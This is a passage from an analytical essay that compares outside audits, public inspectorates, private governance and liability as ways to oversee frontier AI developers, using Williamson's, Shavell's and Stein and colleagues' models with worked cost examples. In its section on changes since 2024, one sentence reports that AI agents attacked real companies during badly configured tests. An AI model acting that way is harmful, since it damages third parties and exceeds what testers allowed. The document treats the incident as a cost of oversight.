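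Williamson therefore relies heavily on the premise that features of the task affect which arrangement is better. He names three, the most important being asset specificity, which is how much value something loses outside one relationship. For an overseer, the main asset of this kind is knowledge of how a particular developer trains, tests and monitors its models. Many firms may compete for the first contract, but the winner learns things its rivals don't know and may have no serious competitor when the contract is up for renewal. Williamson calls this change the Fundamental Transformation.

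The other two features are uncertainty and frequency. Uncertainty makes it harder to rely on a contract, because events occur that the contract doesn't cover. Tadelis and Williamson leave frequency out of their analysis because it has opposing effects. Frequent work helps to justify the expense of a permanent organisation, but it also gives an outside supplier a reason to protect its reputation with the customer. When the customer is the developer, the supplier may be protecting a reputation for leniency.

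### A model in which the costs cross

An example with invented numbers shows what we can and can't infer from a task feature. Suppose an outside audit costs 2 + 3k million dollars a year and a permanent inspectorate costs 8 + k million, where k measures how much developer-specific knowledge the checker needs. The inspectorate's fixed cost is higher because it employs its staff all year, but its total cost rises more slowly with k because the staff keep what they learn and don't renegotiate their access each time.

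| k | Outside audit | Permanent inspectorate | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9 | Audit |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | Audit |
| 3 | 11 | 11 | Equal |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | Inspectorate |
| 5 | 17 | 13 | Inspectorate |

The costs are equal when 2 + 3k = 8 + k, so they cross at k = 3.

Now suppose an analyst knows only that k is higher at developer Y than at developer X. The audit's cost minus the inspectorate's is 2k − 6, which rises with k, so the case for an inspectorate is stronger at Y. But the ranking doesn't show whether an inspectorate is cheaper at either developer, because it is consistent with all three of the following possibilities. If k is 1 at X and 2 at Y, the audit is cheaper at both. If k is 2 at X and 4 at Y, the audit is cheaper at X and the inspectorate at Y. If k is 4 at X and 5 at Y, the inspectorate is cheaper at both.

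An analyst can infer much more from the ranking with one reliable cost comparison. If an inspectorate is cheaper at X, it must also be cheaper at Y, where k is higher, and if an audit is cheaper at Y, it must also be cheaper at X. But if an audit is cheaper at X, either arrangement could be cheaper at Y. These inferences require only that the audit's cost rises faster with k and that the two developers are alike in other respects that affect cost. The analyst doesn't need exact values of k, and the cost lines don't have to be straight. A government with little money for research could therefore measure costs carefully at one developer and draw conclusions about several others.

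The crossing point is sensitive to the assumptions. It equals the gap between the basic costs divided by the gap between the rates at which costs rise, here 6 ÷ 2 = 3. If the audit's cost rose by only 1.5 for each unit of k, the crossing point would move to 12. If two similar developers shared the inspectorate's basic cost equally, the cost per developer would be 4 + k, and the crossing point would move to 1. So the number of developers that an inspectorate serves can matter as much as how unusual each of them is.

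### How Tadelis and Williamson derive the crossing

The example above assumes two cost lines. Tadelis and Williamson derive a crossing from how people respond to incentives. In their model, a buyer needs something from a supplier. Under "market", the supplier controls its own work, and under "hierarchy", a coordinator controls the work of both buyer and supplier. Let s be the probability that no other supplier can take over when something goes wrong, and i the probability that the contract doesn't cover what happens. Costly adaptation occurs only if both conditions hold, so its expected cost depends on x = s × i.

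The supplier bears a share α of its production costs. At α = 1 it works for a fixed price, and at α = 0 the buyer reimburses all its costs. A higher α gives the supplier more reason to cut costs, but also more reason to resist changes that would raise them.

In their numerical example, each unit of effort saves 2 under market and 1 under hierarchy, because people who control their own work can economise more effectively. Effort e costs the supplier e²/2, so the supplier chooses e = 2α under market and e = α under hierarchy. Adaptation, when it occurs, costs 2 + 4α under market and 1 + 4α under hierarchy. Compared with a project in which nobody makes an effort and nothing goes wrong, the net gains are:

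Market: 4α − 2α² − x(2 + 4α)

Hierarchy: α − α²/2 − x(1 + 4α)

The best α is 1 − x under market. Under hierarchy it is 1 − 4x, or zero once x exceeds 0.25. Putting these values into the formulas gives the following results.

| x | Market | Hierarchy | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.88 | −0.18 | Market |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.50 | Equal |
| 0.8 | −1.52 | −0.80 | Hierarchy |

Hierarchy becomes better than market when x exceeds 0.5. Because x is the product of s and i, having an overseer who is hard to replace isn't enough to justify an inspectorate. If s is 0.8 and i is 0.5, x is 0.4 and market is still better. If i rises to 0.8, x becomes 0.64 and hierarchy is better. In the simpler example, k resembles s, and the slopes implicitly include the frequency of surprises.

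The same formulas show why an analyst should compare the best version of each arrangement. Market is better at every possible x if both must use a fixed price (α = 1), while hierarchy is better at every x above zero if both must reimburse all costs (α = 0). The crossing at 0.5 appears only when each arrangement uses the pay scheme that suits it. A study that put auditors and inspectors on identical terms for fairness could therefore find either arrangement better, depending on the terms.

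Two of the model's assumptions fit oversight badly. Tadelis and Williamson hold the value of the finished work constant, so cutting costs is always good in their model. But a fixed-fee auditor may cut costs by skipping the hours in which it would have found a hazard. They also assume the buyer wants the work done well, whereas a developer required to buy an audit may prefer a weak one. The model fits a government deciding whether to hire auditors or employ inspectors better, since the government wants the hazards found.

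Tadelis and Williamson assume that nobody can enforce a promise to intervene only when intervention would do good. Under this assumption, a government cannot hire auditors for routine work and take control only in emergencies. They admit that the assumption is extreme and that real contracts can divide control to some extent. They also expect hybrids near the point where the two arrangements' costs are equal. In these hybrids, the parties keep a contract but add safeguards such as formal audits, disclosure rules and private arbitration. Comparing only a pure audit with a pure inspectorate may therefore leave out the lowest-cost option when the two have similar costs.

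### Franchise bidding and regulation

Williamson's best-known comparison of this kind concerned natural monopolies, markets that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several. Usually a regulator controlled the monopolist's prices. In 1968 Demsetz proposed that companies instead bid for the right to serve the market, so that competition for the contract would keep prices low. The legal scholar Richard Posner applied the idea to cable television in 1972. Tadelis and Williamson object that both men neglected what happens after the auction, when the winner has built equipment it can't move elsewhere. If they are right, Demsetz had compared real regulation with an idealised auction, a version of the mistake he named in 1969.

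Williamson tested the proposal against the case of Oakland, California, which awarded a cable television franchise by competitive bidding in 1970. The winning company fell behind schedule, ran over its expected costs and asked for easier terms. The city renegotiated because replacing the company would have meant more delay and a dispute over the equipment already in place. One case shows that bidding can fail this way, but not how often. It also makes the difference in kind between bidding and regulation less clear, because a city that has to monitor a franchise, check the company's cost claims and settle disputes is doing much of a regulator's work.

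In his 2005 review, Williamson calls franchise bidding a conditional solution, not one that is always worse than regulation. He says it could work for local airlines and possibly for postal delivery. In these industries the assets don't tie the government to one supplier, because the government can own the terminals and post offices, and a company that loses the contract can sell its planes or trucks second-hand.

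By the same reasoning, a public agency could make AI auditors cheaper to replace by owning the test software and keeping complete audit files. The files wouldn't capture everything that experienced auditors know about a developer, and storing them would create another place from which secrets could leak. But the agency would lower k without having to choose a different arrangement.

### Tests of the theory

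According to Tadelis and Williamson, Jeffrey Macher and Barak Richman reported in a 2008 review that more than 900 empirical papers on transaction cost economics had appeared between 1980 and 2004. Most find that outside purchasing does worse, relative to doing the work internally, when assets are more specific or the work is more complex. Williamson founded the field, so his favourable summary deserves some caution. Even so, agreement across many industries is good evidence that these features shift the balance in the direction he predicted.

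This research is weaker evidence about costs. A typical test checks whether companies keep more work in-house when it requires more specialised assets. If they do, the researcher infers that in-house work has become relatively cheaper. This assumes that companies choose the cheaper arrangement, or that competition removes those that don't. As Tadelis and Williamson acknowledge, such studies usually can't measure how much the cost of each arrangement changes. In the crossing model, the studies support the claim that the audit's cost rises faster with k, but they don't locate the crossing point.

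Scott Masten, James Meehan and Edward Snyder tried to estimate the actual costs in a 1991 study of a large naval shipbuilder, which produced some components and services itself and bought others. Such a study is difficult because the company's records show what each item cost under the arrangement the company chose, but not what it would have cost under the alternative.

An invented example shows how this can mislead. A company needs four components, which would cost 2, 4, 8 and 10 to make in-house and 6 each to buy. It makes the first two and buys the others. Its records show an average cost of 3 for the components it made and 6 for those it bought, so making components seems to cost half as much as buying them. But if the company had made all four, the average would have been 6, the same as for buying.

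Masten, Meehan and Snyder accounted for the missing costs with a censored regression, a statistical method that models how the company chose. The method helps, but its estimates depend on assumptions about costs that nobody observed. Tadelis and Williamson describe the study as a first step.

Data on AI oversight will have the same gap. Anthropic volunteered to host embedded evaluators, and developers that volunteer are probably those that expect it to cost them least. Their expenses may be a poor guide to what the arrangement would cost a developer that resisted it.

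### Remediableness and the status quo

Under Williamson's remediableness rule, an analyst should presume that an existing arrangement is efficient unless someone can describe a better feasible one and put it in place with expected net gains, after subtracting the cost of switching. The rule applies to both public and private arrangements, and it excludes any alternative that works only if regulation or bargaining costs nothing.

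In the crossing model, an audit costs $14 million a year at k = 4 and an inspectorate costs $12 million. Suppose that setting up the inspectorate would cost $15 million and that the government expects it to last five years before AI changes too much. Switching would save only $10 million over that time, so the audit passes the test. But if the inspectorate had existed from the start, it would pass too, because nobody would pay to replace it with a more expensive audit. So at the same value of k, the test favours whichever arrangement came first.

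This isn't necessarily a defect, because it would be wasteful to spend $15 million to save $10 million, however the government came to have an audit. The charge of favouring the status quo is more serious when the switching cost comes from resistance. If part of the $15 million goes to overcoming the developers' lobbyists, the developers can make the existing arrangement "efficient" by lobbying harder. Tadelis and Williamson reply that a critic can rebut the presumption by showing that the obstacles are unfair. This is a reasonable concession, but fairness isn't a transaction cost, so someone has to decide which obstacles count by some means other than comparing costs.

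The presumption is also weaker for AI oversight than for ordinary business contracts. Williamson expects inefficient contracts to disappear because both parties can gain by replacing them. But oversight mainly benefits the public, who don't sign the contract between a developer and its auditor, so an arrangement that suits both signatories may survive even if it does badly for everyone else. The existing arrangements are also very new. The White House accord dates from September 2026, so its survival so far is hardly evidence that nothing better is feasible.

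Requiring critics to describe a feasible alternative is still useful. The objection that six evaluators can't audit a frontier laboratory is a stronger argument for an inspectorate if the critic also says how many inspectors a government could recruit, how long that would take, and what the inspectors would be allowed to see.

### The costs of authority

The economist Gregory Dow objected in 1987 that Williamson had counted costs unevenly, in effect accusing him of a nirvana approach to hierarchy. In Williamson's theory, people exploit gaps in contracts when they gain from it, and authority can solve this problem because a manager settles the dispute. But the manager may be just as self-interested as the people who signed the contract. An analyst who counts opportunism among suppliers but ignores it among managers will underestimate the costs of authority.

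Inspectors have authority over developers and can misuse it. They might delay a safe model because they would be blamed for an accident but not for a delay, demand documents they don't need, or go easy on a company that the government favours. The cost of this misuse can change the result of the crossing model. If it is $4 million a year at every developer, the inspectorate's total cost becomes 12 + k, and the crossing point moves from 3 to 5. If it is 2k, because inspectors who know a developer well can do it more harm, the total becomes 8 + 3k. The lines are then parallel, and the audit is $6 million cheaper at every value of k.

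Williamson's defenders can answer that he did count many of these costs. He argues that an owner who takes over a supplier can manipulate the accounts to its own advantage, that managers interfere too much, and that promotion comes to depend on politics instead of merit. He regards the firm as a last resort, to try after markets and hybrids have failed. He is even more critical of the public bureau for its very weak incentives and costly procedures, though he thinks it works better than the alternatives for some tasks, such as foreign affairs.

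The reply is a fair account of Williamson's prose but a less fair one of the model he published with Tadelis 25 years after Dow's article. The coordinator in that model aims to maximise total profit and never abuses the position, and hierarchy's only disadvantage is that the supplier's effort saves less money. Tadelis and Williamson concede that researchers understand the weaknesses of bureaucracy much less well than those of markets. An analyst who uses their results to argue for an inspectorate should therefore add the costs of authority separately. These costs should also be added for private overseers, who hold authority too if a developer can lose its legal protection when they disapprove.

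### The claim that private governance costs less

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) claims that private governance would have lower transaction costs than traditional regulation. He proposes that a government commission license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm others cause by misusing their models. The commission would periodically audit and re-license the private bodies. If it revoked a body's licence for negligence, every developer certified by that body would lose its protection.

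Ball's reason is that developers and private bodies can define, monitor and enforce rules among themselves more cheaply than government regulators can. He cites Williamson's 1985 book in support but gives no cost figures. Elsewhere he offers indirect evidence, such as the outdated computer systems and inadequate funding of the US agency that enforces export controls on AI chips. Underfunding is a reason to expect poor work from a public body, but it doesn't show that a private body would do the same work for less. Ball also expects philanthropists to fund private governance generously, which would change who pays without reducing the total cost.

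Williamson's theory doesn't support a general claim of this kind, because under it, which arrangement has lower costs depends on the task. Private contracting has the advantage when the supplier is easy to replace and surprises are rare. Ball describes nearly the opposite conditions. He says that developers update models almost weekly, and he expects private bodies to have specialised expertise and a structure tailored to the developers they oversee. A tailored overseer is hard to replace, which raises s, and constant change raises i. Both increases favour hierarchy in the model of Tadelis and Williamson. Ball could reply that his scheme is a hybrid, with the threat of revocation as its safeguard, and that Dow's costs of authority count against an inspectorate. These are good points, but they don't settle which arrangement has lower costs.

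One comparison in Ball's own paper favours a public scheme. He reports that victims in American injury lawsuits receive roughly 50 per cent of the compensation awarded, and the rest goes to lawyers and administration. Under the government's Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which replaces lawsuits with an administrative procedure, they receive an estimated 85 per cent. The programme handles a much narrower range of injuries, so the gap may partly reflect easier cases. The comparison still shows that private parties don't always settle matters more cheaply than a public body.

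To support the claim, a researcher would have to compare the total costs of doing the same work equally well. The private total must include the private bodies' spending, the developers' staff time, the commission's licensing and audits, disputes over revoked certificates, and the writing of several competing sets of standards. The public total must include the inspectorate's budget, the developers' staff time, legal challenges, and any misuse of authority. Suppose a private body spends $6 million per developer and an inspectorate spends $9 million. If licensing and duplicated standards add $4 million per developer to the private scheme, it costs $1 million more than the public one.

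If Williamson is right, any private advantage should also be smaller at developers that are harder to understand and where surprises are more frequent. A private scheme that remained cheaper even at the most unusual and fastest-changing developers would be strong evidence for Ball. If private bodies were cheap in the first year but raised their fees once developers could no longer easily switch, that would count against him. Records of how many staff hours and weeks each kind of overseer needed to revise its standards after an unexpected hazard would help separate the cost of adapting from the cost of routine checks.

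Ball suggests the simpler test of letting developers choose between his scheme and the existing legal system. Their choices would show which they prefer, but developers don't bear all the costs. A company might join because protection from lawsuits is worth more to it than the audit fee, while taxpayers fund the commission and some injured people lose a legal claim. The test also compares the scheme only with ordinary liability, so even if every developer joined, that would not show that private bodies cost less than a public inspectorate.

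## Observable features that indicate which arrangement costs less

In the crossing model, an inspectorate becomes cheaper than an outside audit once the overseer needs enough knowledge of one developer. Nobody can directly observe how much knowledge the overseer needs, so an analyst has to find a proxy for it. Stein and colleagues looked for such proxies in existing auditing regimes. Legal economists have done something similar for the older choice between regulating a dangerous activity in advance and letting its victims sue afterwards.

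### What makes a proxy valid

A feature of the task can serve as a proxy for an unmeasured cost difference if it moves with that difference in a known direction, it doesn't also track something that favours the rival arrangement, and the overseen party can't easily alter it.

A feature that predicts how much oversight will cost may not predict which arrangement costs less. If every new model adds $1 million a year to the cost of an audit and the same amount to the cost of an inspectorate, the number of models is a good predictor of what oversight will cost but doesn't indicate which arrangement is cheaper. It helps to rank the two only if a new model adds more to the cost of one than to the cost of the other.

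A feature that favours one arrangement can be misleading if it also favours the other. In the crossing model, each extra unit of k, the developer-specific knowledge that the overseer needs, shifts the comparison by $2 million in the inspectorate's favour. Suppose an analyst uses AI specialists' salaries as a proxy for k, and each step up in salaries goes with one more unit of k. High salaries also make it hard for a government with fixed pay scales to recruit. If each step costs the inspectorate an extra $3 million in consultants' fees, the net shift is $1 million in the audit's favour, and an analyst who knew only about the first effect would recommend the wrong arrangement.

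Developers can also alter some features on purpose. The Illinois Act applies only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a developer could stop a training run just short of that. If many did so, the threshold would no longer separate the more dangerous models from the rest. The number of incidents a developer reports is even easier to change. Market concentration is much harder to change because no company controls its rivals' sales.

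Even a proxy that meets all three conditions gives only the direction of the shift, so the analyst still needs at least one reliable cost comparison to tell which arrangement costs less.

### Seven factors and their proxies

Stein and colleagues studied eight American auditing regimes and the European Union's regime for large online platforms. They described each regime by seven factors that affect what kind of auditor it needs. Because direct measures were usually unavailable, they used a proxy based on public information for each factor. The table shows the proxy readings for cybersecurity audits of nuclear power plants.

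| Factor | Proxy | Nuclear cybersecurity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the risk | Length of international (ISO) standards, and share still in development | Over 2,000 pages, under half in development | Medium |
| Potential harm to third parties | Impact and likelihood in the UK's National Risk Register | "Catastrophic" | High |
| Cost of verification | Invasiveness of the audit procedure | Inspections and simulations | Medium |
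| Sensitivity of information | Official rules on classifying documents | "Restricted" | High |
| Market concentration | Herfindahl index | 1,500 | High |
| Rarity of skills | Salary | $122,000 | Medium |
| Public concern | Google News results over five years | 43 million | High |

The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squared percentage market shares of the companies in an industry. A monopoly scores 10,000, and an industry of a hundred equal-sized companies scores 100.

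Stein and colleagues use "criticality" to mean the combination of potential harm, uncertainty, cost of verification and sensitivity of information. When criticality is high, they expect the quality and independence of an audit to matter most, which favours public bodies. In a large market with many companies, they expect efficiency to matter more, which favours private auditors. Nuclear cybersecurity fits this pattern, since public bodies judge the evidence, check the auditors and share evidence collection with the plants' own staff.

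Several of the proxies are doubtful under the three conditions, most clearly the length of standards. Stein and colleagues reason that riskier industries need more standards and that some of their risks will remain undetected. But a long, settled standard can also mean that engineers understand the risk well and have agreed on how to test for it, which makes private auditing easier. The share of standards still in development is a better proxy because unfinished rules indicate uncertainty more directly.

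Salaries have the recruitment problem described above. They also measure how scarce a skill is, which differs from Williamson's asset specificity. A nuclear cybersecurity analyst may earn a high salary because many employers want the same skills, whereas knowledge of one developer's internal systems may be worth little anywhere else.

The news counts depend heavily on the search terms. Stein and colleagues found 43 million results for "cyber security nuclear plant" but only 50,000 for "cybersecurity power grid". The public is unlikely to worry 860 times more about nuclear plants than about the power grid, and writing "cyber security" as two words may account for part of the gap. For aviation they searched for "plane", but for advanced AI they used a much more technical term, "AI foundation model", which returned 6.5 million results. They therefore rate public concern about AI as medium in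 their appendix, although they call it high in the main text.

The invasiveness of the procedure is a more direct proxy for cost. An experiment in the setting where people use a product generally takes more resources than a simulation. Stein and colleagues would have preferred to use the average cost of an audit in each industry but could not get the data.

### From proxies to ranks

Stein and colleagues rated each factor as high, medium or low, converted the ratings to 3, 2 and 1, and averaged them. They then plotted the industries by rank, with public involvement on one axis and criticality plus market concentration on the other. The following table shows the ratings used for the second axis and their totals, calculated with the same numbers. The last column ranks the industries by public involvement, from most to least.

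| Regime | Harm | Uncertainty | Verification | Sensitivity | Concentration | Total | Public involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | High | Medium | Medium | High | High | 13 | 1 |
| Aviation | Medium | Medium | High | High | High | 13 | 2 |
| Medical software | High | Medium | High | Low | Low | 10 | 3 |
| Online platforms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | 10 | 4 |
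| Defence contractors' cybersecurity | Medium | Low | Low | High | High | 10 | 5 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | High | Low | Low | High | Medium | 10 | 6 |
| Telecoms devices | Low | Low | Medium | High | Low | 8 | 7 |
| Company accounts | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | 7 | 8 |
| Securities ratings | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | 8 | 9 |

Public involvement tends to be greater where the total is higher. Most of the evidence comes from the two ends of the table, since the four regimes in the middle have the same total.

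The middle of the ranking also depends on how Stein and colleagues applied their own cut-offs. They set "high" concentration at an index above 1,000 and "low" at 500 or less, but rated defence contractors high with an index of 176 and the power grid medium with 211. Telecoms devices, at 557, should be medium but are rated low. Medical software and online platforms have the same entry for potential harm (limited impact, with a likelihood of 1 to 5 per cent), yet medical software is rated high and online platforms low. They may have had good reasons to override the cut-offs, but applying them in these four cases would lower medical software to 8 and raise telecoms devices to 9. Telecoms devices, where private parties do most of the auditing, would then look more critical than medical software, where a public body does.

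The averages fail the invariance test because their order can change with the numbers assigned to the ratings. Across all seven factors, aviation averages 2.43 and medical software 2.29, but if "high" counts as 5 instead of 3, medical software leads by 3.43 to 3.29. Nuclear cybersecurity stays ahead of both under any set of numbers that keeps the ratings in order. Its published average of 2.66 leaves out one of its three medium ratings, but the corrected figure of 2.57 is still the highest of the nine.

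The uncertainty about AI is much larger than any of these errors. Stein and colleagues give advanced AI an average between 1.7 and 2.86, depending on how the industry develops and which audit is considered. AI would rank below the cybersecurity of defence contractors at the bottom of that range and above nuclear cybersecurity at the top. The proxies therefore do not settle whether AI needs the most public oversight of any industry in the study or rather little.

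### The three-step logic

Stein and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by asking about each type of audit separately instead of about AI as a whole. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Decide whether the audit is critical. If it is, the auditor should be a public body or someone whom a public body appoints. A developer may choose its own auditor only where the risks are well understood and the test is standardised.
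2. Ask who has, or can efficiently build, the necessary staff, expertise and access. A large volume of audits favours private firms, provided that they don't need sensitive information.
3. Choose the type of auditor whose strengths match the answers.

Governance audits examine a company's documents and procedures, such as how it assesses risks and who is responsible in an emergency. Security audits check how well the company protects its models and data from theft. Stein and colleagues would leave both mostly to private firms, with a public body accrediting the auditors and penalising poor work. They make an exception for some security audits, because these reveal information that would be dangerous if it leaked.

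Who should test the models themselves depends on the depth of access. In a black-box test, the evaluator sees only a model's inputs and outputs. In a white-box test, the evaluator can also examine its internal workings, and a grey-box test falls in between. Private firms could run standardised black-box tests, such as sets of multiple-choice questions. A public body should take part directly in grey- and white-box tests for critical risks such as help with biological weapons, because these tests need rare expertise and can reveal ways to misuse a model. One heading in the paper recommends public involvement in "Gray- and Black-Box" evaluations, but this is evidently a slip, since the abstract and the text beneath the heading both refer to grey- and white-box access.

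Stein and colleagues asked 11 experts from AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits how many people each kind of audit would need if risks became critical. They estimated that an automated benchmark would take one to three people for a week, and that expert attempts to make a model misbehave would take 10 to 100 people for a month. Even if the benchmark took three people and the expert attempts took only 10, the expert attempts would need more than ten times as much work. A ministry could therefore confidently rank the two costs without knowing either one precisely. It couldn't infer from these estimates that a public body would do the larger job more cheaply.

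*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that private auditors should carry out the assessments, as in financial auditing, while public authorities set and enforce the rules, because most governments struggle to recruit and keep enough experts and to keep pace with new models. Stein and colleagues would agree about governance audits, and both papers call for a public body to supervise private auditors, but they disagree about who should run the most sensitive tests of models.

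The disagreement depends partly on which industry AI resembles. Stein and colleagues don't rate company accounts high on any factor, so financial auditing is a poor guide if AI can cause catastrophes. The disagreement also depends on whether governments can hire enough experts. Stein and colleagues expect public concern to give governments the means to build expertise, while *Frontier AI Auditing* expects the shortage of experts to persist. Vacancy rates and staff turnover at public AI institutes would be better evidence on this than a count of news results.

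### Whether regimes that fit their conditions work well

The study describes who audits whom. Its recommendations also assume, following the economist Claude Ménard, that an auditing regime is effective largely because the auditor's characteristics suit the conditions of the industry. Research on transaction costs similarly infers from companies' choices which arrangement is cheaper. But an industry may have public auditors because of an old scandal, a strong lobby, or a government department that happened to employ the right engineers. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that history and politics shape these regimes.

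A plot of ranks would also look the same if every regime had too little public involvement. If public bodies in all nine regimes had half the role they should have, the order of the industries would not change, and critical industries would still have more public auditing than the others. The plot can support the claim that AI should have more public involvement than telecoms devices if AI is more critical, but not the claim that copying the nuclear regime would be enough.

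A regime can have an auditor that suits its conditions and still audit badly. Aviation fits its conditions about as well as any regime in the study, with high criticality and heavy public involvement. Yet the sources that Stein and colleagues list for it include a 2008 news report on a hearing about a "culture of coziness" at the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator.

A direct test would compare regimes with similar conditions but different auditors and check which auditors detect more violations. Without such a test, the association is some evidence that governments have found public auditing useful for dangerous and secretive industries. Similar choices across several industries are weaker evidence if lawmakers copied one regime from another.

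### What has changed since 2024

Stein and colleagues rated AI using information from 2024, when public auditing of advanced models was limited. The European and Illinois laws have since changed who oversees AI developers, but they are not evidence that AI has become more critical.

The cost of verification may deserve a higher rating. The researchers rated it medium for AI but added that it could be high, a rating they reserve for experiments in the setting where people use the product. AI agents have since attacked real companies during badly configured tests. Preventing this requires better isolation and closer supervision, both of which cost money.

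Stein and colleagues rated the sensitivity of information about AI as at least low, because few laws restricted its sharing. Anthropic's redactions of METR's report show that the company considers some of this information very sensitive, whether or not any law classifies it. Using legal restrictions as a proxy for sensitivity will therefore miss sensitive information until lawmakers act. But a developer can exaggerate how sensitive its information is, and an official classification is harder for it to manipulate.

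Embedded evaluators also fit none of the study's four types of auditor: public bodies, auditors that public bodies appoint, auditors that the developer selects, and the developer's own staff. In this scheme, only the developer's staff have internal access. METR is an outside organisation with roughly the access of an internal team, so a table that ties deep access to low independence no longer covers every option.

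The staffing estimates need updating too. Stein and colleagues divided the number of public auditors in each industry by its revenue, then multiplied by $25 billion, the American generative AI industry's revenue in 2024. The aviation ratio gives 600 to 900 staff, the medical-device ratio 100 to 200, and the nuclear cybersecurity ratio 1,250 to 2,000. If revenue quadrupled, each estimate would quadruple, even if the number of developers and models stayed the same. The nuclear figure is also inflated because its denominator is only spending on cybersecurity for nuclear plants, whereas the aviation figure uses the aircraft industry's revenue. The number of models that need testing and the hours each test takes would be a better basis than revenue.

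### Regulation or liability

All four oversight arrangements check a developer before anyone has proved that it caused harm. The alternative is liability, under which the developer pays compensation afterwards and takes care because it expects to pay. Ball's private scheme would protect participating developers from some lawsuits, so assessing it requires knowing what liability contributes.

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which appeared in a law journal the following year, identified four features that determine which is better:

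- whether the regulator or the private party knows more about the risk
- whether the party could pay for all the harm it might do
- whether it might escape a lawsuit
- how much each system costs to administer

Each of these features is easier to judge than the total social cost of accidents, so they can be used as proxies for a difference in cost that nobody can measure directly. For frontier AI, they do not all indicate that the same arrangement costs less.

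**Knowledge of the risk.** Liability leaves safety decisions to the party that would have to pay for harm, which is an advantage if that party knows the most about the risk. A developer knows how it trained a model and which safeguards failed in its own tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* questions whether governments have enough expertise, and Ball observes that developers update models almost weekly. Both points support liability. But Shavell also thought that a public authority may understand technical risks to health and the environment better than private parties do. For AI, a government may know more about who is trying to build a biological weapon and what knowledge they still lack. Inspectors with access to a developer's systems also learn some of what it knows, which can reduce its advantage. This feature therefore favours liability for routine design decisions, and regulation for dangers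 whose assessment depends on secret intelligence.

**Ability to pay.** A company can't pay more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to prevent losses beyond that. If a developer has $5 billion in assets and its model causes $50 billion of harm, it can pay for at most a tenth of that. The largest developers can afford to compensate the victims of ordinary accidents, so this feature favours regulation mainly for catastrophes. A company can also limit what it would have to pay by putting a risky project in a subsidiary with few assets. Making the parent company responsible would limit this.

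**Escape from lawsuits.** Victims may not be able to show which model, if any, contributed to their loss. A criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers is unlikely to reveal which model they used. Harm may also be spread across so many people that no single victim has enough reason to sue. In other cases, a developer's records would identify the model, and a few large victims could afford good lawyers. On balance, the difficulty of suing favours regulation, though a legal duty to keep records would make lawsuits easier.

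**Administrative cost.** *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* suggests that liability may be cheaper to administer than inspection when accidents are very unlikely, because lawsuits happen only after harm, while inspectors must be paid every year. Each lawsuit is still expensive, and Shavell counts legal services, the time of the people involved, and the running of the courts among its costs.

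Whether liability or inspection costs less to run depends on the chance of an accident. If a disaster led to $1 billion in compensation and half of it went on lawyers and administration, roughly the share that Ball reports for American injury lawsuits, liability would cost $500 million to administer each time. At a 1 per cent chance per year, the expected cost is $5 million a year. A hundred inspectors at the salary of a nuclear cybersecurity analyst would cost $12.2 million a year. On these rough figures, liability is cheaper to run until the yearly chance of disaster reaches about 2.4 per cent.

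But developers can't pay for a disaster that is both very rare and very large, so the same feature of AI risk that lowers the cost of running a liability system also weakens the incentive the system is meant to create. The rarity of disasters therefore fails as a proxy in favour of liability, because a proxy must not also track something that helps the rival arrangement.

### Why Shavell recommends using both

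In his companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell shows how the first three features interact. Each party spends an amount x on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). An accident does harm h, which differs from party to party. The best level of care for society minimises the total of spending and expected harm:

x + p(x)h

Under liability, a party with assets y that faces a lawsuit with probability q minimises its own expected cost:

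x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

The term min(h, y) means that the party pays for the harm or hands over all its assets, whichever is less. The party takes too little care if q is below 1 or its assets are smaller than the harm. A party that would do more harm still takes more care, until the harm exceeds its assets.

Under regulation, everyone has to meet the same standard, because the regulator knows how harm varies across the population but not how much harm each party would do. The best single standard suits a party that would do average harm, so safer parties spend too much and more dangerous ones spend too little. Liability therefore uses better information, although it creates weaker incentives than regulation does.

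In Shavell's numerical example, harm ranges evenly from $10,000 to $100,000. His published standards match the accident probability p(x) = e^(−0.1x), under which a party that could do $100,000 of harm should spend $92.10 on care. If the party owns only $60,000 and has a 50 per cent chance of escaping a lawsuit, it expects to pay $30,000 for an accident, so it spends $80.06 on care.

The last column of the next table gives Shavell's standards. The other columns give the average per party of spending on care plus expected harm, calculated from the same formula. With perfect information and full incentives, the average would be $94.62.

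| Assets and chance of a lawsuit | Liability alone | Regulation alone | Both | Best standard when using both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | $94.73 | $96.13 | $94.73 | $70 |
| $70,000 and 65% | $96.17 | $96.13 | $96.04 | $76 |
| $60,000 and 50% | $99.44 | $96.13 | $96.13 | $86.12 |

With regulation alone, the best standard is $86.12. Lowering it would make every party take less care. When parties can also be sued, many spend more than a lower standard requires because they expect to pay for the harm they do. The regulator can then relax the standard, which spares the safer parties some unnecessary expense, while still making those that would otherwise do too little spend more. Shavell therefore concludes that using both regulation and lawsuits is generally best.

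The exceptions are important for AI. In the bottom row, the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to make any party spend more than the standard requires, so liability adds nothing. A developer facing a catastrophe far larger than its assets may be in this row. For smaller harms that victims can trace, the same developer may be closer to the top row. It would make sense for regulators to concentrate on catastrophic risks and leave more of the smaller, traceable harms to the courts.

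The gains from using both can also be tiny. In the top row, adding regulation to liability saves about a tenth of a cent per party, too little to show after rounding. In the middle row, Shavell ranks liability above regulation, but under the formula regulation costs about five cents less, and using both saves another nine. These figures exclude administrative costs, which Shavell left out of the model. If checking compliance cost even a dollar per party, liability alone would be best in the first two rows. The dollar amounts are only illustrative, but ranking joint use first doesn't show that it saves enough to justify the cost of an inspectorate.

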